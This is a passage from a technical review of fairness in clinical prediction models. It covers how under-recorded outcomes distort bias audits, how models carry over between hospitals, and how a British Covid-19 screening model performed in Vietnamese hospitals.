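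The team simulated a fairer programme by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. This raised Black patients' share of the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%. The team also trained three new models on the hospital's data, each to predict a different outcome, without using race as an input.

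| Outcome predicted | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the predicted outcome nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group but changed the models' accuracy much less. The manufacturer confirmed the original finding in 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%.

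Counts of chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of health, because they depend on diagnoses. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap was larger than the study found. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and worse blood sugar than white patients with the same score, and neither measurement requires a diagnosis. The relation between cost and illness depends on who can get care and who pays, so in another country cost might understate a different group's needs, or understate the same group's needs by more.

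### Finding the missing outcomes

Software cannot be relied on to detect under-recorded outcomes. *KAISEN* (2026), a system for auditing clinical risk models, includes a diagnostic that is meant to distinguish disparities caused by the model from those caused by wrong labels. It was right in all 144 simulated tests that had a single cause. When both causes were present, it attributed the disparity to the model in 21 of 48 tests and to the labels in 27. A real hospital may well have both, so anyone evaluating a model there needs information from outside the recorded outcomes.

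The most direct source is chart review, in which clinicians read a random sample of patients' charts and decide who really had the outcome. The sample has to include patients whom the model did not flag. In the first example, 760 of the 1,000 patients had no alert and 40 of those were cases, so reading 200 of their charts would find only 10 or 11. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, get more out of a small sample in two steps:

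1. In each group, they use the reviewed charts to learn how the true outcome relates to the model's score and to other facts, such as age and insurance.
2. They use that relationship to give every unreviewed patient a probability of having had the outcome. The group's sensitivity is the sum of these probabilities among flagged patients, divided by the sum among all patients.

One test of the method used a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, with 872 patients whose charts had been reviewed and 28,766 whose charts had not. The variance of the estimated gap in sensitivity between white and non-white patients was at least 43.5% lower than with the reviewed charts alone. Getting the same precision without the method would take about 1,540 reviewed charts. Even so, the gap was not statistically significant.

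The method assumes that the reviewed charts are a random sample, either of all patients or of the patients in each group. Reviewing only patients with a test result would bring back the original bias. The charts must also contain evidence of the outcome, because a reviewer can find a diagnosis that nobody coded but not an infection that nobody tested for or described.

Linking a health system's records to other sources finds outcomes that happened outside that system. Lee and colleagues, who linked Florida hospital records to insurance claims, counted a patient as having a condition if either source showed it. This assumes that neither source contains false diagnoses and that together they miss none. A disease that no doctor diagnosed will be missing from both. Death registers depend less on doctors' decisions, but the evaluator has to assume that families in every group register deaths equally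 often and that staff can match names equally well for every group.

An evaluator could also choose an outcome that depends less on access to care. The district hospital has few intensive care beds, so its evaluator could replace "died or needed intensive care" with death alone, or with a dangerous fall in blood pressure. Staff must measure the new outcome in everyone, and it must reflect the same degree of illness in each group. Death doesn't quite meet the second condition, because a group that gets worse treatment will have more deaths among equally ill patients. The evaluator would also be testing the model on a slightly different outcome from the one it predicts.

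### Estimating what the records miss

If none of these sources is available, a statistical model of under-reporting may help. Shanmugam and Pierson (2021), in *Quantifying inequality in underreported medical conditions*, developed one for conditions such as intimate partner violence, of which doctors diagnose only about a quarter of cases. It makes three assumptions: recorded cases are all true, every case within a group is equally likely to be recorded, and patients with the same symptoms have the same risk whatever their group. It follows that

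probability of a recorded diagnosis = probability of the disease given the symptoms × the group's *s*

Suppose that, among patients with the same symptoms, doctors record a disease in 30% of group A and 15% of group B. The two groups have equal risk under the third assumption, so group B's *s* must be half of group A's. We cannot tell from the data whether the values are 1 and 0.5 or 0.6 and 0.3, because a rarer disease that is recorded more completely can produce the same records as a more common one that is recorded less completely.

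Comparing true PPVs between the two systems requires only the ratio of their values of *s*. In the first example, the measured PPVs of 60% and 33% have a ratio of 1.8, and so do the values of *s*, 0.9 and 0.5. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 1, so the true PPVs are equal. Correcting the false positive rate requires the actual values of *s*.

The third assumption is the most doubtful for a fairness check, because it rules out one group being frailer in ways the record doesn't show. Shanmugam and Pierson suggest comparing their model with a more flexible one that lets symptoms mean different things in different groups. If the flexible model fits better, the assumptions are wrong, but they may be wrong even if it doesn't.

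Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues take a different approach for diseases that get steadily worse. If doctors usually find the disease late in one group, people in that group have probably gone undiagnosed for longer. The model uses negative tests and the stage at diagnosis to estimate each person's hidden disease, then fills in the diagnoses people would have had if doctors had tested them as often as a well-monitored group. In simulations, the ratio of observed to expected cases in the underdiagnosed group improved from 1.34 to 1.01.

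In the kidney data, the same ratio for people without diabetes improved from 1.55 to 1.01. That is weaker evidence, because the "observed" cases included those the method had filled in. The method also assumes that tests are always right, that the disease progresses equally fast in every group, and that doctors find late disease equally quickly in everyone. The last assumption would be hard to defend at a hospital where some patients live a day's journey away. When the simulated tests missed 10% of early cases and 5% of late ones, the ratio improved only to 1.20. When the underdiagnosed group's disease progressed faster, the corrected model overestimated its risk, with a ratio of 0.90.

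The last remedy is a sensitivity analysis, which repeats the fairness check for every plausible value of *s*. Suppose the district hospital's records give a PPV of 60% for younger patients and 33% for older ones. Its doctors think staff record 80% to 100% of younger patients' cases and 40% to 70% of older patients'. Dividing each measured PPV by *s* gives a true PPV of 60% to 75% for younger patients and 48% to 83% for older ones. The older group's PPV could be anywhere from 27 points lower than the younger group's to 23 points higher, so the hospital can't tell from its records which group has the more reliable alerts.

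It may be easier to calculate how unequal recording would have to be to explain the whole gap in PPV. Here, staff would have to record older patients' cases about 0.55 times as often as younger patients' (33% divided by 60%). If a small chart review put the ratio at 0.8, the true PPV would still be about 30% lower for older patients, so under-recording would explain only part of the gap.

The same approach works for sensitivity, with *s*₁ / *s*₀ as the unknown. If a group's measured sensitivity is 82% and its flagged cases are between one and three times as likely to be recorded as its unflagged cases, its true sensitivity is between 60% and 82%. An evaluator can narrow that range by running the model silently, so that alerts don't prompt extra tests, and by following up a random sample of the patients the model did not flag.

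## What happened when models were tested across hospitals in wealthy countries?

When researchers moved models between well-equipped hospitals, disparities often grew or shrank, and a few disappeared, even where the model's overall AUROC fell only slightly. But few studies report results by group at more than one site, and those that do often have very few outcomes in the smaller groups.

### Gaps in both directions

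Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, used eICU, a public database of intensive care in the United States. Their data covered 70,126 stays at 179 hospitals, but they compared individual hospitals using only the ten with the most stays. For each of the ten, they trained a model on 1,631 stays to predict death in hospital from 14 inputs, including age, vital signs and laboratory results, then tested it at the other nine. They filled in missing values with the average for all hospitals, and reached the same conclusions when they filled them in by other methods.

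The team combined African American, Hispanic and Asian patients into one minority group and compared them with everyone else. The decision threshold was the death rate at the test hospital, so if 6% of patients died there, the model would flag anyone with a predicted risk above 6%. The team also measured the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread out correctly. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones.

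In a second experiment, the team pooled the hospitals into four regions and trained each model on 5,000 stays. These are the medians, with the range of the middle half of results in brackets:

| | Between hospitals | Between regions |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.801 (0.778 to 0.832) | 0.804 (0.795 to 0.813) |
| Calibration slope | 0.853 (0.725 to 0.983) | 0.968 (0.904 to 1.018) |
| Gap in false negative rate, in points | 9.3 (4.6 to 16.8) | 4.0 (1.8 to 7.4) |
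| Gap in calibration slope | 0.159 (0.076 to 0.293) | 0.104 (0.050 to 0.167) |

The table shows the size of each gap but not its direction. The model missed more deaths in the minority group for some pairs of hospitals and in the majority group for others. When models were moved between regions, the false negative gap changed by anywhere from a 33% decrease to a 65% increase. Differences in AUROC between hospitals did not indicate which ones had large gaps.

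Chance probably explains much of this. One of the ten hospitals had only 74 minority patients. At the death rates typical of these hospitals, three to seven of those patients would have died, so missing one more death would raise the false negative rate by 14 to 33 percentage points.

The smaller gaps between regions also fit this explanation. Tripling a sample reduces random error by a factor of about 1.75, which would shrink a 9.3-point gap to 5.3 points if the gap were entirely noise, and the observed gap was 4.0 points. Among models moved from the Northeast to the West, the minority group's false negative rate was 8.1 points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3.8 points lower to 19.7 points higher. The study therefore gives stronger evidence of variation between hospitals in calibration than in disparities.

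### One gap disappeared and another persisted

Röösli, Bozkurt and Hernandez-Boussard (2022), in *Peeking into a black box, the fairness and generalizability*, studied a neural network that uses data from the first 48 hours of an intensive care stay to predict death in hospital. Other researchers had built it on MIMIC-III, the Boston database from the imputation experiment described earlier, and dozens of teams had used it as a benchmark. Röösli and her colleagues tested it in Boston, then on 6,407 stays at Stanford, and then at Stanford again after retraining it on Stanford data.

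| Accuracy of predictions | Boston model in Boston | Boston model at Stanford | Model retrained at Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicaid patients, compared with privately insured | Worse | About the same | Worse |
| Black patients, compared with white | Worse | Worse | Much worse |
| Women, compared with men | About the same | About the same | Slightly better |

The Medicaid gap disappeared when the model was moved to Stanford and returned when the team retrained it on local data. If Stanford had checked only the imported model, it would have found no problem for Medicaid patients, and an update meant to improve the model could then have created one. A fairness result therefore applies to a particular version of a model at a particular hospital.

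The gap between Black and white patients is harder to explain, because a shortage of training data can't be the only cause. Black patients were a small share of the Boston data, but they had 2,016 stays there, compared with 679 for Hispanic patients and 492 for Asian patients. At Stanford, the Boston model worked slightly better for Hispanic and Asian patients than for white patients. The estimates for Black patients at Stanford are also imprecise, because they had only 354 stays there, about 33 of which ended in death. The retrained model was tested on only some of those stays.

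Both are affluent teaching hospitals, but their records had different gaps. Stanford had no respiratory rate for 13.7% of stays, compared with 1.3% in Boston. In Boston, 81% of stays had no recorded height, compared with 9.7% at Stanford. Stanford recorded a heart rate every hour for the first 48 hours in 75% of stays, compared with 20% in Boston. These figures combine all patients, so they don't show whether missing data contributed to the disparities.

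### What a stable AUROC can hide

When the Boston model was tested at Stanford, its AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.827, and its sensitivity at a threshold of 50% fell from 25.5% to 18.6%. It also underestimated the risk of death, predicting an average of 7.0% when 10.2% of patients died. Many researchers would consider the external validation successful based on the AUROC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients and is unaffected if every prediction is too low by the same factor.

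The same thing can happen to a single group. In the invented network, the model flags 120 of the 200 older patients who will deteriorate. Suppose their predicted risks are as follows, and the model predicts half as much risk for every older patient at the district hospital, perhaps because nobody there enters past diagnoses:

| Predicted risk in the network | Predicted risk at the district hospital | Will deteriorate | Will stay stable |
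|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 80 | 80 |
| 30% | 15% | 40 | 100 |
| 10% | 5% | 80 | 620 |

The model ranks the older patients in the same order at both sites, so their AUROC is 0.70 at both. With a threshold of 20%, however, the model no longer flags the patients in the middle row, and sensitivity falls from 60% to 40%. If nothing changes for younger patients, the AUROC gap between the age groups stays the same, but a 20-point gap in sensitivity opens. The false positive rate for older patients also falls, from 22.5% to 10%.

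*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes unnoticed miscalibration over time, for all patients, in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts deaths after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland, its AUROC showed no systematic decline between 2001 and 2011, but its average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6% while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%.

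In their eICU analysis, Singh and colleagues adjusted the threshold to each hospital's death rate. A hospital that kept the developer's threshold could have had quite different gaps.

### Net benefit by group

In the example, the model misses more deteriorations among older patients at the district hospital but raises fewer false alarms. Net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false alarms from the deteriorations caught, shows whether that is better overall. A hospital that chooses a 20% threshold accepts up to four false alarms for each deterioration it catches, so each false alarm counts a quarter as much as a caught deterioration. The older patients' net benefit falls from 75 to 60 per 1,000 (80 − 80 × 0.25), which is as bad as catching 15 fewer deteriorations per 1,000 with no change in false alarms.

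Groups with more illness have more to gain, so researchers often divide net benefit by the group's outcome rate *p*. A perfect model then has a standardized net benefit of 1 in every group. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, while

standardized net benefit of treating everyone = 1 − *w* × (1 − *p*) / *p*

where *w* is again the odds at the threshold. This is zero when the threshold equals the outcome rate. A decision curve plots these values over a range of thresholds. The model is worth using only where it does better than both treating everyone and treating nobody.

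Naderalvojoud, Curtin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of data biases on algorithmic fairness and clinical utility*, used decision curves to study a model that predicts prolonged opioid use after surgery. Prolonged use meant at least one new opioid prescription between 90 and 180 days after the operation. Researchers had developed the model on data from 41,929 Stanford patients, 14.7% of whom had prolonged use. The team tested it on 397,150 patients of the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the US health system for military veterans, where 34.3% had prolonged use.

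Overall AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.70. At Stanford, there were no significant differences between groups, but several appeared at the VHA:

| Group | AUROC at the VHA | Comparison group | AUROC at the VHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 0.68 | Non-Hispanic | 0.70 |
| Depression | 0.68 | No depression | 0.69 |
| Severe other illness | 0.69 | Mild other illness | 0.71 |
| Opioid prescription in the year before surgery | 0.63 | No such prescription | 0.68 |

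The first three gaps are only one or two points. They are statistically significant because the VHA sample is so large. The Stanford test set had 8,301 patients, too few to detect such small gaps reliably, so they may have existed there too. The gap for patients already exposed to opioids is larger. (The team did not count prescriptions in the last 30 days before surgery as prior exposure.)

The decision curves for exposed patients changed much more. The threshold at which treating everyone had zero net benefit rose from about 20% at Stanford to about 50% at the VHA. The formula above shows that this threshold equals the group's outcome rate, so it would have risen by the same amount even with a perfect model. Naderalvojoud and colleagues instead interpret the rise as a loss of clinical utility, reasoning that exposed patients now needed a threshold of about 50% to benefit from the model.

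A higher outcome rate makes it harder for a model to improve on treating everyone. Suppose a model has 60% sensitivity and a 22.5% false positive rate in some group, and the threshold is 20%. If 20% of the group have the outcome, the model's standardized net benefit is 0.375 and treating everyone scores zero. If 50% have it, the model's score rises to 0.54, but treating everyone scores 0.75. The hospital would then do better to offer help to the whole group than to use the model, but an evaluator who looked only at the model's score would report an improvement.

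The opioid model also underestimated risk for exposed VHA patients whenever it predicted a risk below 60%, and it was useful for them over a narrower range of thresholds than for other patients. Retraining on VHA data raised overall AUROC to 0.82 and nearly doubled the net benefit for exposed patients, but the AUROC gap between exposed patients and others remained. A different algorithm, XGBoost, produced a similar gap.

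Differences in record completeness may explain part of the increase from 14.7% to 34.3%. Both the outcome and the exposed group depend on recorded prescriptions. The VHA is an integrated system, while a Stanford patient may get opioids from a family doctor elsewhere. If so, Stanford's records would miss some prolonged use and classify some exposed patients as unexposed.

*Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) proposes judging fairness by comparing each group's standardized net benefit before and after a hospital introduces a model, and trying to raise the lowest. This avoids the problem in the example, provided that "before" reflects what the hospital was doing for each group. If the hospital can't respond to every alert at the ideal threshold, it could set a threshold closer to the ideal for the group with the least benefit. This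 would help that group but might reduce the total benefit.

### Equal but poor performance

A model can perform similarly across groups and still work badly for all of them. *External validation and adaptation of the Computational Barthel Index Tool* tested a tool that predicts how well nursing-home residents will manage daily activities. For predictions 12 months ahead, the average AUROC was 0.582 for men and 0.595 for women. After the researchers adapted the tool to the new data, it rose to 0.734 for men and 0.747 for women. The gap between the sexes was 0.013 both times, but the original tool was not much better than chance (0.5) for either.

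An evaluator can check whether an imported model performs worse than a local one by training a second model on the target hospital's own data and comparing the two. Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues made this comparison in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, using intensive care data from the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Their sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.749 in eICU, where they trained it, and 0.769 in Boston, but a model trained in Boston reached 0.824 there. The same comparison within each patient group would show which groups lose most from using an imported model. The European data would not have allowed this for ethnic groups, because only the US databases recorded race.

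Two other recent studies found little sign of disparities. In *Prediction of Moderate-to-Severe Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury*, a model's AUROC was similar for men and women, and for patients above and below 65, in both the Boston and eICU data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that the model's performance at its sites varied closely with each group's sepsis rate. Beyond that, it found no clear differences by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

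The sepsis result is less reassuring than it seems. Recorded sepsis was more common in white patients, and in the Boston and Michigan study they also had slightly more blood cultures than similar Black patients. If doctors miss more sepsis in Black patients, a model could miss the same cases and the audit would not detect it.

### Should local validation replace external validation?

Some researchers conclude from results like these that hospitals should stop relying on tests done elsewhere. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020), in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, imagine a model that helps one hospital prevent outbreaks of a contagious infection but fails at a partner hospital that lacks the first hospital's policy of restricting antibiotics. They argue that the first hospital should keep using the model, because one that works well in one place can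 be more useful than one that works moderately well everywhere.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, argue that every hospital should test a model on its own past data, then run it on current patients without showing staff the output, adjust it, and repeat the tests regularly. They argue that external validation can't properly assess fairness because a model's effect on patients depends on how local staff respond to its output. A model could have identical false negative rates at two hospitals, and staff could still treat flagged patients from different groups differently.

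Van Calster and colleagues agree that no model is validated once and for all, but they want both more external validation and a local study before use. Testing at many sites shows how much performance varies. They cite a model of Covid-19 deaths tested in 24 cohorts from 16 countries. For a new site, the 95% prediction interval for the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.23 to 1.89. A hospital would therefore know, before collecting any data, that the model might predict about four times as many deaths as occur, or only about half. A prediction interval for the gap in performance between two groups would be just as useful.

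Other papers take positions in between. In *Don't be misled*, La Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues argue that external validation is often neither sufficient nor necessary before a hospital uses a model. *From bedside to bench* considers it essential for any tool used beyond the setting where it was developed. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* recommends local validation for a model that one institution will use and external validation for wider use.

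*Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare* found that simple models trained only on local data often beat complex models trained elsewhere. This supports developing models locally, but a local model can still have disparities, as the retrained Stanford model did.

Local testing has broad support, so the main disagreement is about how much results from other hospitals add. The Medicaid gap is a good reason to test fairness locally, since it appeared in Boston but not when the same model ran at Stanford. But local tests need enough outcomes in each group. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 patients with the outcome (or without it, if that group is smaller). Stanford had about 33 deaths among Black patients in nearly five years of data. A smaller hospital that repeated the check every year would see disparities appear and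 disappear by chance, and results pooled from many other hospitals might be a better guide.

Local validation also depends on the quality of local records. Youssef and colleagues would compare the silent model's predictions with "the clinical ground truth", but the district hospital doesn't have this because its records leave out many older patients who die at home. As a result, the model seems more sensitive than it is. Repeating the test every year would repeat the error, and adjusting the model to fit those records could build the error into its predictions. Mitchell, Dee and Celi, in *Generalisability through local validation*, warn that continuing to under-represent data-poor regions may perpetuate global health inequity.

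## What happened when models moved between high-income and lower-income countries?

In the best-documented case, researchers tested a British Covid-19 screening model in two Vietnamese hospitals, and it performed poorly in both. A second model, which they trained on patients from both countries, ranked Vietnamese patients fairly well but flagged nearly all of them. Neither test compared groups of patients within a Vietnamese hospital, and such comparisons seem to be rare in lower-income countries.

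### A British model in Vietnam

In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to estimate whether emergency patients had Covid-19, using their first vital signs and blood tests. The aim was to let staff isolate likely cases before the laboratory result arrived. The training data came from Oxford patients in the first wave of the pandemic, each matched by age with 20 people who had come to the hospital before Covid-19 existed. The researchers then tested the model on later Oxford patients, at three other UK hospital groups, and at infectious disease hospitals in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi.

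The model could use only the 14 inputs that every hospital's data contained. The Vietnamese hospitals did not routinely measure C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, on admission. Their registry also lacked counts of eosinophils and basophils, two kinds of white blood cell that had been strong predictors in the UK. Leaving out inputs like these lowered the AUROC in Oxford from about 0.87 to 0.80.

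Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Clinical Machine Learning*, a doctoral thesis, gives the results for each hospital. These are for a neural network:

| Tested in | Patients | Had Covid-19 | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, second wave | 22,857 | 8.8% | 0.803 | 71.8% | 72.5% |
| Portsmouth | 37,896 | 5.3% | 0.816 | 83.5% | 59.2% |
| Birmingham | 10,293 | 4.3% | 0.776 | 69.0% | 74.3% |
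| Bedfordshire | 1,177 | 12.2% | 0.804 | 68.8% | 74.0% |
| Ho Chi Minh City | 1,820 | 74.7% | 0.577 | 90.8% | 13.9% |
| Hanoi | 1,611 | 65.4% | 0.515 | 83.1% | 15.9% |

The model flagged 86% of the patients in Ho Chi Minh City who did not have Covid-19, yet an evaluator who looked only at missed cases would conclude that it served that city best. In Hanoi, it flagged uninfected patients slightly more often than infected ones. An XGBoost model did even worse, with AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.478.

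Doubtful diagnoses do not seem to explain the low AUROC in Hanoi. The records there did not specify the type of Covid-19 test for 604 patients, but when the team included only the 880 patients with a PCR test, the most reliable kind, the AUROC was still 0.492.

The team also trained a new model at each Vietnamese hospital on the earliest fifth of its patients, used the next fifth to set the threshold, and tested the model on the rest. In Ho Chi Minh City, the local model had an AUROC of 0.664, compared with 0.562 for the Oxford model. In Hanoi, the figures were 0.662 and 0.489. Training on about 360 local patients in one city and 320 in the other therefore worked better than training on more than 11,000 from Oxford. Each local model also outperformed the Oxford model when tested at the other Vietnamese hospital, with AUROCs of 0.639 in Hanoi and 0.608 in Ho Chi Minh City.

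The Oxford model's AUROC was 0.80 in Oxford but 0.56 in Ho Chi Minh City, and local training brought the AUROC up to only 0.66. The remaining gap of 0.14 could be due to a harder diagnostic problem, less informative measurements or the small number of training patients.

### One model for both countries

In *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, Yang, Clifton and colleagues (2024) compared hospitals rather than kinds of patient. They trained models on pooled data from the four UK hospital groups and the Ho Chi Minh City hospital, which supplied 2.6% of the training patients (1,092 of 42,385). According to Yang's thesis, they left out the Hanoi data because it had more missing predictors.

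Without Hanoi, the models could use 19 inputs, including the eosinophil and basophil counts. The team still left out C-reactive protein, bilirubin, albumin and urea, even for UK patients, because the Ho Chi Minh City hospital did not routinely measure them on admission. Using the same inputs allows a like-for-like comparison between hospitals, but a UK hospital would probably prefer a model with the extra inputs, and the fairness results might not hold for that model.

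These results are for uncorrected models. The study also tested several ways to narrow the gaps between hospitals, with some success. The UK sensitivities and specificities come from subtracting the Vietnamese patients from the published totals.

| Model and test patients | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, UK | 0.859 to 0.909 | 78% | 79% |
| XGBoost, Ho Chi Minh City | 0.836 | 98.9% | 15.9% |
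| Neural network, UK | 0.853 to 0.901 | 79% | 76% |
| Neural network, Ho Chi Minh City | 0.723 | 97.1% | 17.0% |

XGBoost's AUROC was almost as high in Vietnam as in the UK, but the model flagged 347 of the 364 Vietnamese test patients as having Covid-19. It missed 3 of the 276 who had the disease and cleared only 14 of the 88 who did not.

The false positive rate, 84% for the Vietnamese patients and 21% for the UK patients, shows the problem much more clearly than sensitivity or PPV. Sensitivity was 21 points higher in Vietnam, and PPV was 79%, compared with about 24% in the UK. But 76% of the Vietnamese patients had Covid-19, so flagging all of them would have produced a PPV of 76%.

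Failing to clear any of the 88 uninfected Vietnamese patients barely affected the pooled results. The test set had 30,290 uninfected patients, so clearing all 88 would have raised overall specificity by only 0.3 percentage points. Yang and colleagues measured fairness by how much sensitivity and false positive rate varied across the five sites. For XGBoost, the standard deviation was 0.086 for sensitivity and 0.264 for false positive rate. The second figure is large enough to raise concern, but it doesn't show which hospital differs or in which direction.

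### What a shared threshold does

The team chose a single threshold for all five sites to give a sensitivity of about 90% in a pooled validation set. But about three-quarters of the patients in Ho Chi Minh City had Covid-19, compared with about 5% of the UK training patients, so their odds of infection were more than 50 times as high even before taking blood test results into account.

If a model's inputs reveal which hospital a patient is in, even indirectly, the model will learn how common infection is at each hospital. Suppose it flags patients at a 10% risk. Before test results are considered, an average UK patient has a 5% risk, so results that roughly double the odds of infection would trigger a flag. An average patient in Ho Chi Minh City has a 75% risk, so the results would have to cut the odds by a factor of about 27 to avoid one. All these risk estimates could be correct, as in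 the earlier label shift example.

Whether this matters depends on what the alert is for. Isolating nearly everyone may be right if the hospital wants to isolate every patient with a risk above 10%, but an alert for 347 of 364 patients doesn't help staff decide who should get a bed if there are 50 isolation beds.

A higher threshold would help in that case, because the joint XGBoost model ranked patients fairly well. If the scores of infected and uninfected patients followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.836 would allow a specificity of about 54% at a sensitivity of 90%. The model would then clear about 48 of the 88 uninfected patients instead of 14, but it would miss about 28 infected patients instead of 3. The Oxford model also flagged nearly everyone in Vietnam, but no threshold could have made it work well, because its scores hardly separated infected patients from uninfected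 ones.

The shared threshold probably affected UK patients too. About 270 of the 944 infected patients in the validation set were Vietnamese. If the model detected 99% of them, it could reach 90% sensitivity overall while detecting only 86% of infected UK patients.

### Different patients or different measurements?

All the Vietnamese data came from intensive care units and all the UK data from emergency departments, so the effect of the country can't be separated from the effect of the care setting. The two Vietnamese hospitals were also designated Covid-19 hospitals that mainly took severe cases. Their uninfected patients typically had other infections, such as bacterial pneumonia, while some uninfected patients in a UK emergency department had only a broken leg. Because of this difference in patients, known as a spectrum effect, the model might have had low specificity in a UK intensive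 care unit too.

Severity of illness may explain less than the term "intensive care" suggests. Yang and colleagues note that in lower-income countries, intensive care is often the only place where patients can get oxygen or intravenous fluids. Many of those patients would be on an ordinary ward in a richer country.

The Oxford patients used to train the first model also caught Covid-19 earlier, by June 2020, while the Vietnamese patients came to hospital between late 2020 and December 2022. *Training and testing of a gradient boosted machine learning model*, which describes a model for South African emergency departments, warns that any Covid-19 model's validity depends on the circulating variant and how many people are vaccinated. The Oxford model might therefore have done worse by 2022 even in Oxford.

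Staff also measured some of the inputs differently. The joint-training team compared the hospitals' data using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A value of 0.7 could mean that 85% of patients at one hospital and 15% at another have a respiratory rate of 18 or less. Between Ho Chi Minh City and each UK site, the statistic was 0.64 to 0.80 for respiratory rate and temperature. It was below 0.5 for every other input, and for all inputs between UK sites.

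Yang and colleagues suggest that busy nurses may not have counted breaths carefully unless a patient looked unwell. They also point out that the Vietnamese hospital used non-digital armpit thermometers, which give less detailed readings. The statistic can't confirm either explanation, because it would also be high if the patients really breathed faster or had more fever.

A consistent error, such as armpit readings that are always half a degree too low, would shift every patient's log-odds equally in a simple model such as logistic regression, so sensitivity and specificity would change but the AUROC wouldn't. Random errors from rounding and careless counting would also change how the model ranks patients, which usually lowers the AUROC.

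In the joint-training study, retraining the neural network without temperature raised its AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City from 0.723 to 0.768 and barely changed its overall AUROC. Retraining it without respiratory rate lowered the AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City to 0.694. Temperature therefore seems to have made the model's predictions worse there, while respiratory rate was still useful even if nurses counted it hurriedly. A real difference in how often Covid-19 patients had a fever, rather than a measurement problem, could also explain the temperature result.

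A check of record completeness can also miss poor measurement. One Vietnamese patient's haemoglobin is recorded as 11 grams per litre, which is barely compatible with life. Someone may have entered 11 grams per decilitre, a much more ordinary value, without converting it. A completeness score would still count this as good data because the field is filled in.

The same thing could create a disparity at the invented district hospital. Suppose that, among deteriorating patients who are breathing fast, 40% of the older ones and 10% of the younger ones don't look breathless, and a hurried nurse enters 18 breaths per minute for them without counting. Every patient has a recorded respiratory rate, but the model's input data show fast breathing in only 60% of the older patients, compared with 90% of the younger ones. An evaluator could look for an implausible number of identical values, then watch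 how nurses take the measurement.

Models that use images may depend less on these habits. *Classifying abnormalities in chest radiographs from Vietnam using deep learning* reports an F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and PPV) of 0.668 for a model trained on Vietnamese X-rays. It cites a score of 0.653 for another team's model, trained on data from elsewhere and tested on Vietnamese patients. The scores are close, but the two teams may have tested their models on different patients.

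Both Vietnamese hospitals probably keep better records than most in the country. Yang and colleagues chose registry data because trained staff had collected them and only a minority of Vietnamese hospitals had enough routine clinical data in digital form. A model might perform worse at a hospital with less complete records.

### A mortality model tested by country income

A model for patients with cirrhosis, or severe scarring of the liver, had less trouble across income levels. *Enhancement of Inpatient Mortality Prognostication With Machine Learning* (2025) used data from 7,239 patients at 115 centres around the world, 11.1% of whom died in hospital. The researchers trained a random forest on data from the day of admission and reported its AUROC by the World Bank's income categories:

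| Country income | Share of patients | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| High | 34% | 0.806 |
| Upper-middle | 41% | 0.867 |
| Low or lower-middle | 22.5% | 0.768 |

The AUROC was lowest in the poorest countries but highest in the middle group, so it did not rise steadily with income. The lowest figure is also imprecise. If the researchers calculated it from the quarter of patients they set aside for testing, it is based on about 400 patients and, at the average death rate, about 45 deaths, so it could easily be off by 8 points in either direction.

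The cirrhosis model was trained on data from countries at every income level, so its validation didn't test a move from rich countries to poor ones. The mix of training data may be why it held up better than the Oxford model, although predicting death from cirrhosis is also a different problem from diagnosing Covid-19. External validation on 28,670 veterans in the US, a high-income country, gave an AUROC of 0.859. Only 4% of those veterans were women, so the result is weak evidence of whether the model works equally well for both sexes.

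Calibration could also differ even where AUROCs are similar. *Global disparities in mortality and liver transplantation*, an earlier analysis of 3,884 patients from the same registry, compared deaths by country income after adjusting for disease severity. According to VCU Health, a hospital group in Virginia, the risk of death was more than twice as high in low-income countries. If two patients look equally ill on admission but only one can get treatment, a model that doesn't account for access to treatment will underestimate the untreated patient's risk.

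Researchers can also develop accurate models with data from hospitals in lower-income countries. *Explainable machine learning models for mortality prediction in patients with sepsis* reports AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.87 for four models developed with intensive care data from a lower-income setting. SOFA, a standard severity score, had an AUROC of 0.77 on the same data.

### The missing comparison within hospitals

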